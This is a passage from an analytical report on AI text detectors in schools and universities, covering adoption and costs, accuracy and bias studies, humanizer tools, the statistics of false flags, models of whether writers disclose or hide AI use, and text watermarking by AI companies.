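The best figures on use come from American secondary schools. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that 43% of teachers of grades 6–12 regularly used detectors, another 27% had tried one, and 29% never had. The nationally representative survey covered 806 teachers between June and August 2025, according to K-12 Dive and NPR. The 43% is well below the two thirds in the 2024 survey mentioned earlier, but the two surveys may have asked different questions, so use may not have fallen.

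The survey counted teachers rather than schools, and a teacher can use a free detector without the school knowing. Written rules are often missing. *84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026) reports that only 33% of school staff surveyed in Wisconsin and 29% of those surveyed elsewhere in the US said their district had a formal AI policy. The samples were not representative, but they suggest that many teachers have to decide for themselves what a detector's score means.

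There seems to be no comparable count for universities. WSU and Mount Royal list universities that have rejected detectors, but they compiled the lists to support their own positions, so the lists cannot show what share of universities has rejected detectors.

Turnitin's detector was free at first. In *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability*, Alvarado (2024) informed San Francisco State users that Turnitin had told California State University campuses the trial would end on 1 June 2024 and the feature would then cost extra. For *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism* (2025), The Markup obtained the prices through public records requests. In 2025 the basic plagiarism checker cost Cal State campuses $2.71 per student, and the version with AI detection cost $3.19. The detector added 48 cents per student, or about $14,000 a year for a campus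 of 30,000.

Only six campuses bought it on those terms. The central administration then paid about $100,200 towards a larger deal, which gave 16 more campuses access at $3.12 per student. The press reports much larger sums, but they mostly cover plagiarism software. Undark (2025), for example, reports that 57 Californian institutions spent more than $15 million on Turnitin. One of them, Cal Poly, cancelled its contract because too few of its faculty used Turnitin to justify the cost.

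School districts pay similar amounts. Broward County in Florida has a three-year Turnitin contract worth more than $550,000, according to NPR, which comes to about 80 cents per student per year. Shaker Heights pays GPTZero about $5,600 a year for 27 teachers, or roughly $207 each. The licence fee may be small compared with the cost of staff time if staff follow the rules, because they then have to look for other evidence and talk to the student after each flag.

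### The case for keeping detectors

Supporters hope that detectors will deter students from using AI where it is not allowed. The University of Chicago says Pangram may do so, and advises instructors to announce in the syllabus that they will use it. The university gives no data on whether the announcement changes what students do.

Saving time is a more concrete benefit. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 71% of teachers said that student AI use had added the burden of working out whether work was the student's own. Broward's director of innovative learning told NPR that Turnitin saves teachers time by scanning work quickly. The more false flags a detector produces, the less time it saves. In preliminary findings from interviews at Chicago, instructors found detectors most useful when they reduced manual checking or pointed to something specific to discuss, and least useful when they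 seemed to make a judgement that instructors considered their own.

Detectors could also make things fairer for students who do not use AI. Some students told the Office for Students about pressure to use it, which visible checks might ease. Mount Royal University argues that detectors make things less fair, because students who lightly edit AI text tend to avoid detection, while students who write formally without AI risk being falsely flagged. Which effect is larger depends on how many students edit AI text and how often the detector is wrong.

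Switching off the official detector does not stop accusations either. Instructors still have suspicions, and some will paste essays into a free website, as may have happened in Maryland. Arcadia wanted to keep Turnitin's detector partly to limit uploads of student work to "unvetted sites". Scanning every essay also treats all students alike, whereas instructors acting on hunches may more often suspect students who write in a second language. These are good reasons to compare a detector with what instructors would do without one. A university that cancels its detector could ban outside ones, as Curtin has, though such a ban is hard to enforce too.

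### What replaces them

Most of the universities that cancelled a detector want to change the assessments instead. Curtin uses a two-lane system, which the University of Sydney developed and WSU also recommends to its instructors. Lane 1 is supervised work, such as exams, interactive oral assessments, skills demonstrations and industry placements, where staff can forbid AI. Lane 2 is unsupervised work, such as essays and reports. Students may generally use AI for this work, but they must be able to defend what they submit and may have to declare how they used AI.

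The main difficulty is ensuring that enough of a degree comes from Lane 1. From January 2027, every Curtin course must verify learning either in each unit or across the course as a whole. Until secure assessments have covered all of a course's learning outcomes, educators must have reasonable confidence, without using a detector, that at least half of the assessment represents students' own work.

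A supervised exam cannot test everything that a long research essay does, such as finding sources and revising an argument over several weeks. For exams taken on computers, Brown University warns that lockdown browsers, which restrict what a student can do on the computer during a test, may conflict with accessibility tools and cannot stop anyone from using a phone. University-managed computers would be more secure but expensive to provide in large numbers.

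Oral checks let students keep writing essays at home. Mount Royal recommends oral defences, in-class writing and drafts submitted in stages. DeJager reports that some schoolteachers already add an oral component to written work or go back to pencil and paper. A student who can explain an essay may still have had help from AI, but the teacher learns whether the student understands it. Oral checks take staff time for every student, while a detector creates work only when it flags someone.

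Process records take less time to collect. Curtin lets educators encourage students to use Grammarly Authorship or Turnitin Clarity, which partly show how a student wrote a text. The university planned to introduce Clarity in the second semester of 2026, so it remains a Turnitin customer even without the detector. A record of steady drafting can help a student whom an instructor suspects, but it cannot show where the ideas came from. Instructors may also treat a missing record as suspicious, even if the student wrote by hand or in another program.

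## Accuracy tests of detectors on human, AI and rewritten text

One reason the University of Waterloo gave for dropping Turnitin's detector was bias against students whose first language is not English. The best-known evidence of that bias is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, which Liang and colleagues published in 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. They ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. The detectors flagged an average of 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no errors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

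Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues suggest that detectors penalise writers with a limited range of expression, whose wording is easier to predict. The sample was small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large between the two groups of writers. The groups also differed in age and task as well as first language.

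In *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, an article for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, Do (2026) still uses the 61% figure to argue that detectors are most likely to accuse multilingual students. Do, who runs an education technology company, acknowledges that error rates vary widely between tools. However, the figure describes seven tools from early 2023, when detectors were generally poor. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* quotes another 2023 test that found 14 tools "neither accurate nor reliable", but says newer commercial tools perform far better.

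### Second-language writers in newer tests

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had access to nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with about five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants almost certainly wrote the essays from 2020 to 2022 without AI, because the last deadline in that period fell one day after ChatGPT's release. GPTZero wrongly labelled at least one essay as AI-written, with high confidence, for 0.8% of those applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The error rates per essay were lower.

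Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. This is better evidence about current commercial detectors than the 2023 test, though people applying to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many first-year students. The low rates also depend on which results count as flags. Both detectors can label a text "mixed", meaning partly AI-written. When the researchers counted GPTZero's mixed labels as AI and accepted less confident results, its false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

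Free detectors can still be as inaccurate as those from 2023. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rate ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple measure of predictability. RoBERTa, an older trained classifier, flagged 93%.

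A rate of 0% is less impressive if the detector flags almost nothing. In *Humanized but Still True*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tried Binoculars at its official threshold, and it flagged hardly any of the AI text in their development data.

Park and colleagues did not include manuscripts by native speakers, so their results show the detectors' error rates but not whether they were biased. They did compare each manuscript with a version revised by a native-speaking editor. If detectors simply penalised second-language English, editing should have reduced the false positives. It did for MAGE, a trained classifier, whose false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%. But the rate for Fast-DetectGPT, which measures predictability, rose from 25% to 32%. The direction of any bias may therefore depend on the detector, and professional editing can make human writing more likely to be flagged.

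### Choosing a detector by capping false positives

An institution that worries mainly about false accusations can start by setting the highest share of human texts it will let a detector wrongly flag as AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call this a policy cap. If the cap is 0.5%, or one human text in 200, the institution runs each detector on texts it knows to be human and adjusts the threshold until the detector flags no more than that share. It then compares how much AI text each detector misses at that threshold.

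Raw detector scores are not always comparable, even within one product. In Jabarian and Imas's data, the Pangram threshold that best separated human from AI text was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.

One test used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, taken from news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models write matching passages of similar length. When each detector could wrongly flag at most 0.5% of human passages as AI, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of any model's text, Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, depending on the model, and GPTZero missed all of it. When the cap was 1%, Pangram missed at most 0.3%, Originality.ai at most 14% and GPTZero at most 2.9%.

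GPTZero's sudden recovery comes from about 14 human passages. It flagged 0.7% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could stay below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. With a slightly looser cap or a slightly different sample, it would have looked like a good detector throughout. The sample is also too small to test the study's strictest cap, 0.01%, because even one false flag in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, which is the rate Pangram had at that cap.

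The method is more useful to a university than the ranking, since none of the six genres is student essays. A university could repeat the test on essays written before 2022, ideally setting the threshold on one batch and measuring errors on another. Length also affects error rates. On passages under 50 words, about as long as a short answer on an application form, false positive rates reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero in the worst genre.

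### Ordinary human and AI text

More recent tests also show low false positive rates for the leading commercial detectors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested versions from June 2026 on passages by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, pooled student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and academic writing from public test sets. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a check of detectors on web pages from a control period, before AI text was common online. In the table, a text counts as flagged if the detector labelled it AI-written or scored it above 0.5.

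| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Isley and colleagues | Essays from 2020–2022 (share of applicants) | 0.3% | 0.8% | Not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 0.01% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 English documents | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

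Finding no errors is stronger evidence when the sample is large. As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no errors on n texts, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. For the 9,687 documents, that is 0.03%. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) also found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero, but it tested only 200 texts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Desai and colleagues include a Pangram employee, but the tests without a Pangram author had broadly similar results.

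Turnitin is not in the table, even though most of the universities in the previous section bought it. The company's own figure of 0.7% may be right, but Pangram's results can't confirm it.

The detectors also recognise ordinary AI text. Epoch AI had three leading models write 297 passages from short, plain requests, and no detector missed more than two. In the larger collection that Desai and colleagues used, Pangram caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. AI text in languages other than English is harder to detect. Pangram caught about 71% of the non-English AI text in a multilingual test set, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

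Detectors miss more AI text when the AI imitates a particular author. Epoch AI found that Pangram missed 10% of such passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, all three missed about a quarter or more. These figures count "mixed" verdicts as misses, and counting them as catches would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6%.

Commercial detectors may disagree about a text even if each has a low error rate. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second mixed or AI-written. Nobody knows which detector was right about those 118 articles. A "human" result from a second detector therefore gives someone accused of using AI some support, but the second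 detector may also miss more AI text.

### Chatbots and people as detectors

Desai and colleagues found that the best general-purpose models now match specialised detectors at identifying AI text, a task on which chatbots were unreliable until recently. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents and caught 97% of the AI texts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate on prose and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

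Accuracy depends heavily on the model. In a smaller sample of 860 documents, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled about 14% of the fully human texts as AI-written, and GPT-4o, from 2024, classified the prose correctly only 55% of the time. An instructor who asks whichever chatbot is available could therefore get a good answer or a nearly worthless one. Universities that ban detectors will also find the ban harder to enforce now that an ordinary chatbot can be used as one.

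Unlike most detectors, these models can also be asked where a text's ideas came from, which is closer to what NIH cares about. On stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon, another leading model, did so only 30% of the time. Desai and colleagues had few such stories, and the result may not carry over to grant applications.

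Staff who rely on their own judgment seem to do worse than a good detector. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had labelled 68% as AI-written, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because the officers' answers were checked against GPTZero's labels, the test measures agreement with GPTZero rather than accuracy.

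### Human text that AI has revised

Errors are harder to define when AI revises a text that a person wrote. Desai and colleagues used test sets in which any human text that has passed through a language model is labeled as AI prose. In the lightest case, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score it on these texts. The general-purpose models' labels matched the test sets' strict definition about 80% of the time.

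Two writers who follow the same rule on AI editing could get opposite results from a detector because they use different chatbots. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested Originality.ai on Arabic articles. The detector correctly classified about 92% of the untouched human articles. After the lightest polishing, it classified 23% of them as human if GPT-4o had polished them and 90% if Claude Sonnet 4 had.

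*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) draws the strongest policy conclusion from results of this kind. The researchers collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. A Gemini model revised each abstract, with and without the full article for context, and wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The researchers ran Pangram and GPTZero on every version at a threshold of 0.5, then ran them again after putting the texts through a humanizer, Undetectable AI. These are the results for the recent abstracts.

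| Version of the abstract (2023–2025) | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Revised by AI from the abstract alone | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Newly written by AI from the article | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest AI editing carries a higher risk of punishment than using a humanizer to evade detection. The second and fourth rows support this for detector flags, but it is less certain that the editing counts as honest. They describe it as a stand-in for permitted assistance, yet they told the model to improve the prose and did not limit it to correcting grammar. Many universities that allow proofreading would not allow editing of that kind.

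Unusually, the researchers counted the revised abstracts as AI when calculating how much AI text the detectors missed, but as human when calculating the risk to honest writers. A flag on a revised abstract is therefore a success in the first calculation and an error in the second. Which label is right depends on the university's rule.

The flags in the first row may not be false positives, because some of the published authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. The researchers treat this gap as a sign that detectors are unfair to the humanities, but neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013–2015, in any field. If theologians' ordinary prose looked like AI text, the detectors should have flagged some of the older abstracts too. More AI use in theology, or a recent change in how theologians write, would fit the data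 better.

### Humanizers

In the last row of the table, the two detectors missed more than 96% of the AI versions after a humanizer had rewritten them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found almost the opposite for Pangram. It missed at most 5% of their AI passages in any genre after a different humanizer, StealthGPT, had rewritten them. Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21% of these passages, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

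Pangram flagged only 3.4% of all the humanized AI versions in the abstract study. Two of the three AI versions began as human text, which might have made them easier to disguise, but this can't be the main reason for the low rate. Even if every flag fell on the newly written abstracts, which made up a third of the total, Pangram would have caught only about 10% of them.

The type of text is a more likely explanation. The abstracts were formal and short, averaging about 180 words. Epoch AI also found that scientific prose was the easiest for an imitating AI to pass off as human. Jabarian and Imas's sample included no academic writing. Pangram missed none of their humanized novel excerpts, which were several times longer than an abstract.

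The studies' different thresholds may also have affected their results. Karr and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, and Pangram's scores for the recent abstracts averaged only 0.03 to 0.04 after humanizing. Jabarian and Imas calculated a separate threshold for each genre, and the one for short reviews was below 0.01. With a threshold that low, Pangram might have flagged many of the humanized abstracts, though possibly with more false positives.

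Detection also depends on which humanizer is used, and the same humanizer can do well in one test and badly in another. Wang and colleagues examined the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard that runs AI-written texts through 11 commercial humanizers and scores the output with seven commercial detectors. The detectors gave Undetectable AI's output an average probability of 13% of being human, the lowest of the 11, while averages for the other tools ranged from 18% to 96%. Yet Undetectable AI had evaded Pangram and GPTZero almost completely on the abstracts. Buyers therefore can't know whether a humanizer will work on their text, and institutions can't assume that their detectors will catch humanized text.

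Humanizers can also damage the text. Wang and colleagues wrote a program to check whether numbers, dates, names and passages in quotation marks survived the rewriting. Each tool rewrote 20 documents that contained at least one such detail. All 11 tools changed or dropped a detail in at least 35% of these documents, and the worst did so in 65%. Most changes were to quotations, but 9 of the 15 quoted passages were text such as sample phrases and rhetorical questions, where rewording does little harm. When only numbers and names are counted, the tools altered between 11% and 58% of the documents that contained any.

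With about 20 documents per tool, the differences between tools are unreliable. The checker also counted a few harmless changes as errors, such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years", and only AI systems validated it. Even with these limits, the overall finding suggests that submitting humanized text without checking it is risky. A student could evade the detector and then face questions about a quotation that isn't in the source.

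Tools that evaded detection better tended to preserve fewer details, but the link was too weak to rule out chance. The tool Undetectable AI was the easiest to detect, yet it altered at least one detail in 55% of its documents, one of the higher rates. An open humanizer that the researchers tested on US government texts kept at least 97% of numbers and names but reworded at least two thirds of the quotations. Most of those were statements by named people.

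### Light and heavy rewriting

Rewriting can also make AI text easier to detect. Baidya and colleagues had a small language model rewrite ChatGPT answers lightly, then rewrite the result more heavily. They compared each version with 200 human answers, using five trained classifiers on two sets of questions. On one set, the classifier BERT caught 93% of the original AI answers, 99.5% of the lightly rewritten ones and 85% of the heavily rewritten ones.

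The proposed explanation is that the second model adds its own patterns to those of the first. Heavy rewriting removes more of the patterns the classifiers learned, but it moved many texts only to the borderline between AI and human.

Light rewriting did not always make text easier to detect, although the paper describes this benefit as universal. For DistilBERT, the smallest classifier, the detection rate on one set fell from 99.5% to 89.5% after light rewriting and to 67.5% after heavy rewriting. The experiment also used old and fairly weak models to write and rewrite the answers. Still, it shows that running a text through another AI does not guarantee a lower score, and the range of results for commercial humanizers supports this.

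### How developers retrain detectors

A detector's error rates apply only to the version tested, and developers retrain their detectors regularly. Pangram trains its detector in rounds, according to Ren and colleagues and *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025). After training a first version, the company looks for texts close to the line between human and AI writing and adds more of them to the training set. After several rounds, the detector should make fewer mistakes on unusual human writing.

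Developers can train detectors on text from new language models and known humanizers, but this takes time. Pangram has trained a version for humanized text. Ren and colleagues tested Pangram after the release of GPT-5.4 and found that it recognised only 34% of that model's rewritten scientific abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on older models. Epoch AI later found that Pangram detected every passage GPT-5.5 wrote from plain prompts. Those passages were new compositions, not rewrites of human abstracts, so this result does not prove that retraining had fixed the problem with rewritten abstracts.

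Evaders have an advantage in timing, because a public detector stays the same between updates while they adapt to it, and its developer learns of a new method only later. Ren and colleagues had an automated system search for ways to rewrite text that would defeat Pangram, and Pangram's detection rate on AI abstracts fell from 96% to 27%. Few students would put in that much effort, but a company that sells humanizers might.

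Ren and colleagues propose that detectors should adapt to the texts they receive. AI texts tend to resemble one another, even after a humanizer has rewritten them. A detector that examines a whole batch at once can therefore look for a group of similar texts that differ from known human writing, without anyone labelling them first. This approach caught 93% of the rewritten abstracts that Pangram had mostly missed.

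The method needs many texts of the same kind, such as a large class's essays or a round of grant applications. It also works only if human and AI writing remain different enough to tell apart, and Ren and colleagues warn that they may not. A university that used it would have to explain to students that their scores depended partly on their classmates' submissions.

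## Calculation: what a flag proves and which responses it rewards

Accuracy tests start with texts of known origin and count how many of them a detector flags. An instructor with a flagged essay has to work in the other direction and ask how likely it is that AI wrote it. The answer depends on the detection rate d, the false positive rate f and the base rate p. Of all submitted texts, a share dp are AI texts that the detector flags, and a share f(1 − p) are human texts that it flags by mistake. The chance that AI wrote a flagged text is therefore

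dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p))

The table shows this calculation for 10,000 texts and an illustrative detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate.

| Base rate | Flagged AI texts | Flagged human texts | Chance that AI wrote a flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

### How much the unknown base rate matters

*Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two rates and gets 91% for a base rate of 10%. Mount Royal University adopted the paper's argument that a score cannot show that misconduct is more likely than not if the base rate is unknown.

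The calculation supports the weaker conclusion that a flag makes AI authorship more likely than not whenever the base rate is above f ÷ (d + f), about 1.1% here. A university can be fairly confident that AI wrote more than one essay in 90 without knowing its exact base rate.

Bassett and colleagues make a stronger argument when they question the false positive rate. Developers measure it on essays written before generative AI, and students who now read a lot of AI text may have started to write like it. If the true rate for some kind of writing were 10%, a flagged text would have a 69% chance of being AI-written at a base rate of 20%, down from 96%. At the 61% false positive rate that Liang and colleagues found for TOEFL essays in 2023, the chance would be only 27%, so most flagged writers would be innocent.

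"More likely than not" is also a low standard when the penalty is severe. In the table's middle row, a university that punished every flagged student would punish 80 honest ones, each on evidence that looked 96% certain.

Even a high probability of AI involvement doesn't settle a case. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that different kinds of evidence are needed to show that a text resembles machine writing, to trace how it was produced, and to establish that a particular person wrote it in particular circumstances. The formula gives the chance that AI was involved, but it cannot show whether a student asked for a whole essay or for help with permitted polishing. Only something like a supervised exam can certify who wrote a text.

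### Forty essays and a second detector

Each essay a student hands in is another chance of a false flag. If f is the false positive rate, the chance of at least one false flag over n essays is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Northern Illinois University uses 10 essays as an example of a first-year student's workload. With a false positive rate of 1%, an honest student would have about a 10% chance of being flagged in the first year and, at the same pace, about 33% over four years. With a rate of 0.1%, the four-year chance would be about 4%.

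The formula assumes that errors on different essays are independent, but a detector that misjudges a student's style once will probably do so again. Similarly, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that false positives on web pages clustered within websites, apparently because page templates triggered the detector. If errors cluster by student, fewer than 33% of honest students will ever get a flag, but some will get several. A hearing board might take the second flag as confirmation of the first even though both have the same cause.

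Some institutions tell staff to confirm a flag with another detector. If two detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were unrelated, both would flag only one human text in 10,000. A text flagged by both would then have a 99% chance of being AI-written, even if only 1% of all texts were. If the detectors made exactly the same errors, the chance would still be 48%, the same as after one flag.

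The evidence on shared errors is more mixed than Bassett and colleagues suggest when they compare agreement between detectors to a consensus among phrenologists. In the 2023 test on TOEFL essays, unrelated errors would have led all seven detectors to flag at most about three essays. All seven flagged 18, so they were reacting to the same features. Park and colleagues tested four detectors that rely on simple measures of predictable wording, and each flagged at least 99.8% of the same human manuscripts, so agreement among those four is no evidence that AI wrote a text.

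*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found the opposite for two detectors built in different ways, an open version of Pangram and Binoculars. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Checking a flag with a different type of detector can therefore add some evidence. But the result may not carry over to essays, because errors caused by a student's formal prose may not follow the same pattern as errors caused by web templates.

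The same study found that detectors tend to miss the same AI texts, especially when the same company made them. On one test set, the commercial Pangram detector missed 36% of the AI texts that the open version had missed, but only 4% of those the open version had caught. If a student answers a flag with a "human" result from a related detector, that result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

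An instructor who tries three unrelated detectors and acts if any of them flags the essay roughly triples the false positive rate, from 1% to about 3%.

### A writer's four options

Detectors also affect what people choose to do. Suppose a writer's institution allows AI but requires disclosure. The writer gains b from using AI, perhaps in time saved or a better grade, and loses S if sanctioned for hiding it. Editing AI text to avoid a flag takes effort worth c and lowers the detection rate from d to e. A writer who discloses loses r, for example because readers think less of the work.

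The numbers in the table are illustrative, with b = 20, S = 100, d = 0.9 and c = 5. They are based on the assumption that every flag leads to the sanction.

| Option | Payoff | e = 0.2, r = 15 | e = 0.05, r = 15 | e = 0.05, r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI unedited, hide it | b − dS | −70 | −70 | −70 |
| Use AI, edit, hide it | b − c − eS | −5 | 10 | 10 |
| Use AI, disclose it | b − r | 5 | 5 | 12 |
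| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disclosure is the best option when the detector still catches 20% of edited text, but editing is better when it catches only 5%. If the loss from disclosure is then reduced from 15 to 8, disclosure becomes the best option again, even if the detector doesn't improve.

Editing is better for the writer than disclosure whenever c + eS is less than r. The benefit of using AI doesn't affect the comparison, because the writer gets it either way. With r at 15, editing is better if the detection rate after editing is below 10%. Measured rates fall on both sides of that threshold. In the accuracy tests, Pangram caught at least 95% of passages run through one humanizer and about 3% of abstracts run through another.

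An institution could also raise the sanction. In the middle column, the sanction would have to more than double, to above 200, before disclosure beat editing, whereas r would only have to fall below 10. A heavier sanction would also hurt honest writers more. The table gives abstaining a payoff of 0, but someone who never uses AI still faces an expected loss of fS from false flags, which would rise from 1 point to 2 if the sanction doubled. Lowering r to encourage disclosure also has a drawback, since some people who would have abstained will now use AI and declare it.

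Under a ban, disclosing AI use means admitting a violation, so r is about as large as S. Abstaining is then best if the detector catches 20% of edited text, and hidden use is best if it catches 5%.

The assumption that every flag leads to a sanction is unrealistic, because most universities require evidence beyond a flag. If only one flag in five led to a sanction, edited use would yield 11 even in the first column, well above disclosure, and unedited use would yield 2. Rules that protect honest students from a detector's mistakes therefore also weaken the detector as a deterrent, unless instructors have other ways to find hidden use.

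Editing also makes flags less reliable as evidence. Suppose AI wrote 20% of texts and every AI user edits, which lowers the detection rate from 90% to 5%. The chance that AI wrote a flagged text then drops from 96% to 56%, although the false positive rate has not changed. Bassett and colleagues argue that such a detector mostly identifies students who lack skill with AI or access to better tools.

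### Switching to another model

A writer can also switch to a different model, which avoids one company's text watermark because each company has its own key. A classifier may still catch the text, since it can recognise output from many models. In the example above, a writer gains nothing by switching to a model whose output the classifier still catches 90% of the time. Results in *LLMTrace* (2025) suggest that some models' output is harder for current detectors to recognise.

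In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that OpenAI had an unreleased text watermark. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2024), OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark and a rival did not. In the same survey, 69% expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations. A separate survey that OpenAI commissioned that month found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one.

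People can want AI text in general to be detectable, but not their own, without contradicting themselves. The 30% who said they would use ChatGPT less are a weak guide to behaviour, because they were only saying what they would do, and "less" could mean anything from a few fewer prompts to leaving.

OpenAI confirmed the report and said it had delayed because of the issue's complexity and the likely effects beyond the company. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. TechSpot thought the 30% was probably the main reason for the delay.

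*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that a company that watermarks alone risks losing users to rivals that don't. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) nevertheless expects AI companies to provide watermarks to business clients that want them. It argues that companies have much less incentive to help readers identify AI text, since they would be producing evidence that their own tools were involved.

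The EU's marking requirement has changed the companies' position, because it applies to every provider in the EU market. In July 2026, Anthropic was one of about 190 signatories to the EU's code of practice on marking. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. As recently as August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's marking was mainly for images and audio, and MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* described ChatGPT, which half of the consumers it surveyed used, as still free of watermarks. OpenAI now has its own text watermark, textGrain.

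Switching between the largest companies' models therefore increasingly means exchanging one watermark for another. But Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content* promises marks from launch only for models released on or after 2 August 2026, with support for earlier models to follow. People who run an open model on their own computers can also leave out a watermark, because they control how the model picks words.

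Most students and job applicants probably have little incentive now to switch AI providers to avoid a watermark, because few instructors or employers can check for one. The incentive would grow if one company opened its checking tool to universities and the others did not.

### What published models add

The four-option model treats AI use as all or nothing. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) model writers who choose how much of the work to give to AI and how much to edit afterwards. They prove that a detector can lead some people to use AI more, no matter how severe the penalty is.

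Their result concerns writers whose own prose the detector would flag. Suppose a text free of clichés is worth 50 points to such a writer if the arguments are their own and 70 if they are AI's. Clichés take 5 points off their own draft and 30 off the AI draft. Removing them takes effort worth 15 points for their own draft and 31 for the AI draft, more than the 5 and 30 points it would gain. Without a detector, they therefore leave the clichés in and write the text themselves, which yields 45 points rather than 40. A detector with a heavy penalty forces them to remove the clichés. Their own edited draft then yields 35 points and the edited AI draft 39, so they use AI.

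In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, a detector cannot have this effect if writers are unable to edit their work to avoid detection, or if the feature it detects makes writing better. Even then, the detector can lower the quality of the work, because people who cut back on AI lose whatever it did better than they do. The researchers assume that writers know exactly where the threshold is, but a student who cannot see the score rarely does.

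Disclosing AI use hurts some people more than others. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models an online platform where creators' audiences differ in how much they mind an AI label. When AI content is moderately valuable, creators with the most hostile audiences avoid AI, those with the most accepting audiences disclose it, and those in between hide it. A disclosure rule therefore gives a biased picture of who uses AI, because users with more to lose by disclosing are more likely to hide it.

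Wu and colleagues also find that the platform's most profitable penalty for hidden AI use falls as AI improves, eventually to zero, because punishing good AI content costs the platform revenue. That reasoning does not apply to a university, which wants to know what its students can do. In the model, honest creators can always clear themselves through a free appeal, but students have no such guarantee.

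Abstaining may also be worth less than 0 when competitors use AI. In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) study people whose work both builds skill and shows it to employers. When weaker candidates can buy AI output, stronger ones have to submit more to stand out, so the strongest may work harder than before AI existed. For education, they assume the essay has no market value. In their main scenario, nobody gains from access to AI and many lose, including the strongest students, who buy no AI output themselves.

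A perfect watermark would end this trade in education, but Cetemen and Ozdenoren find its overall effect ambiguous, partly because the strongest students were already overworking before AI. Where the output is itself useful, as in paid writing, a watermark can also destroy value.

### Misjudged risks and the wish to comply

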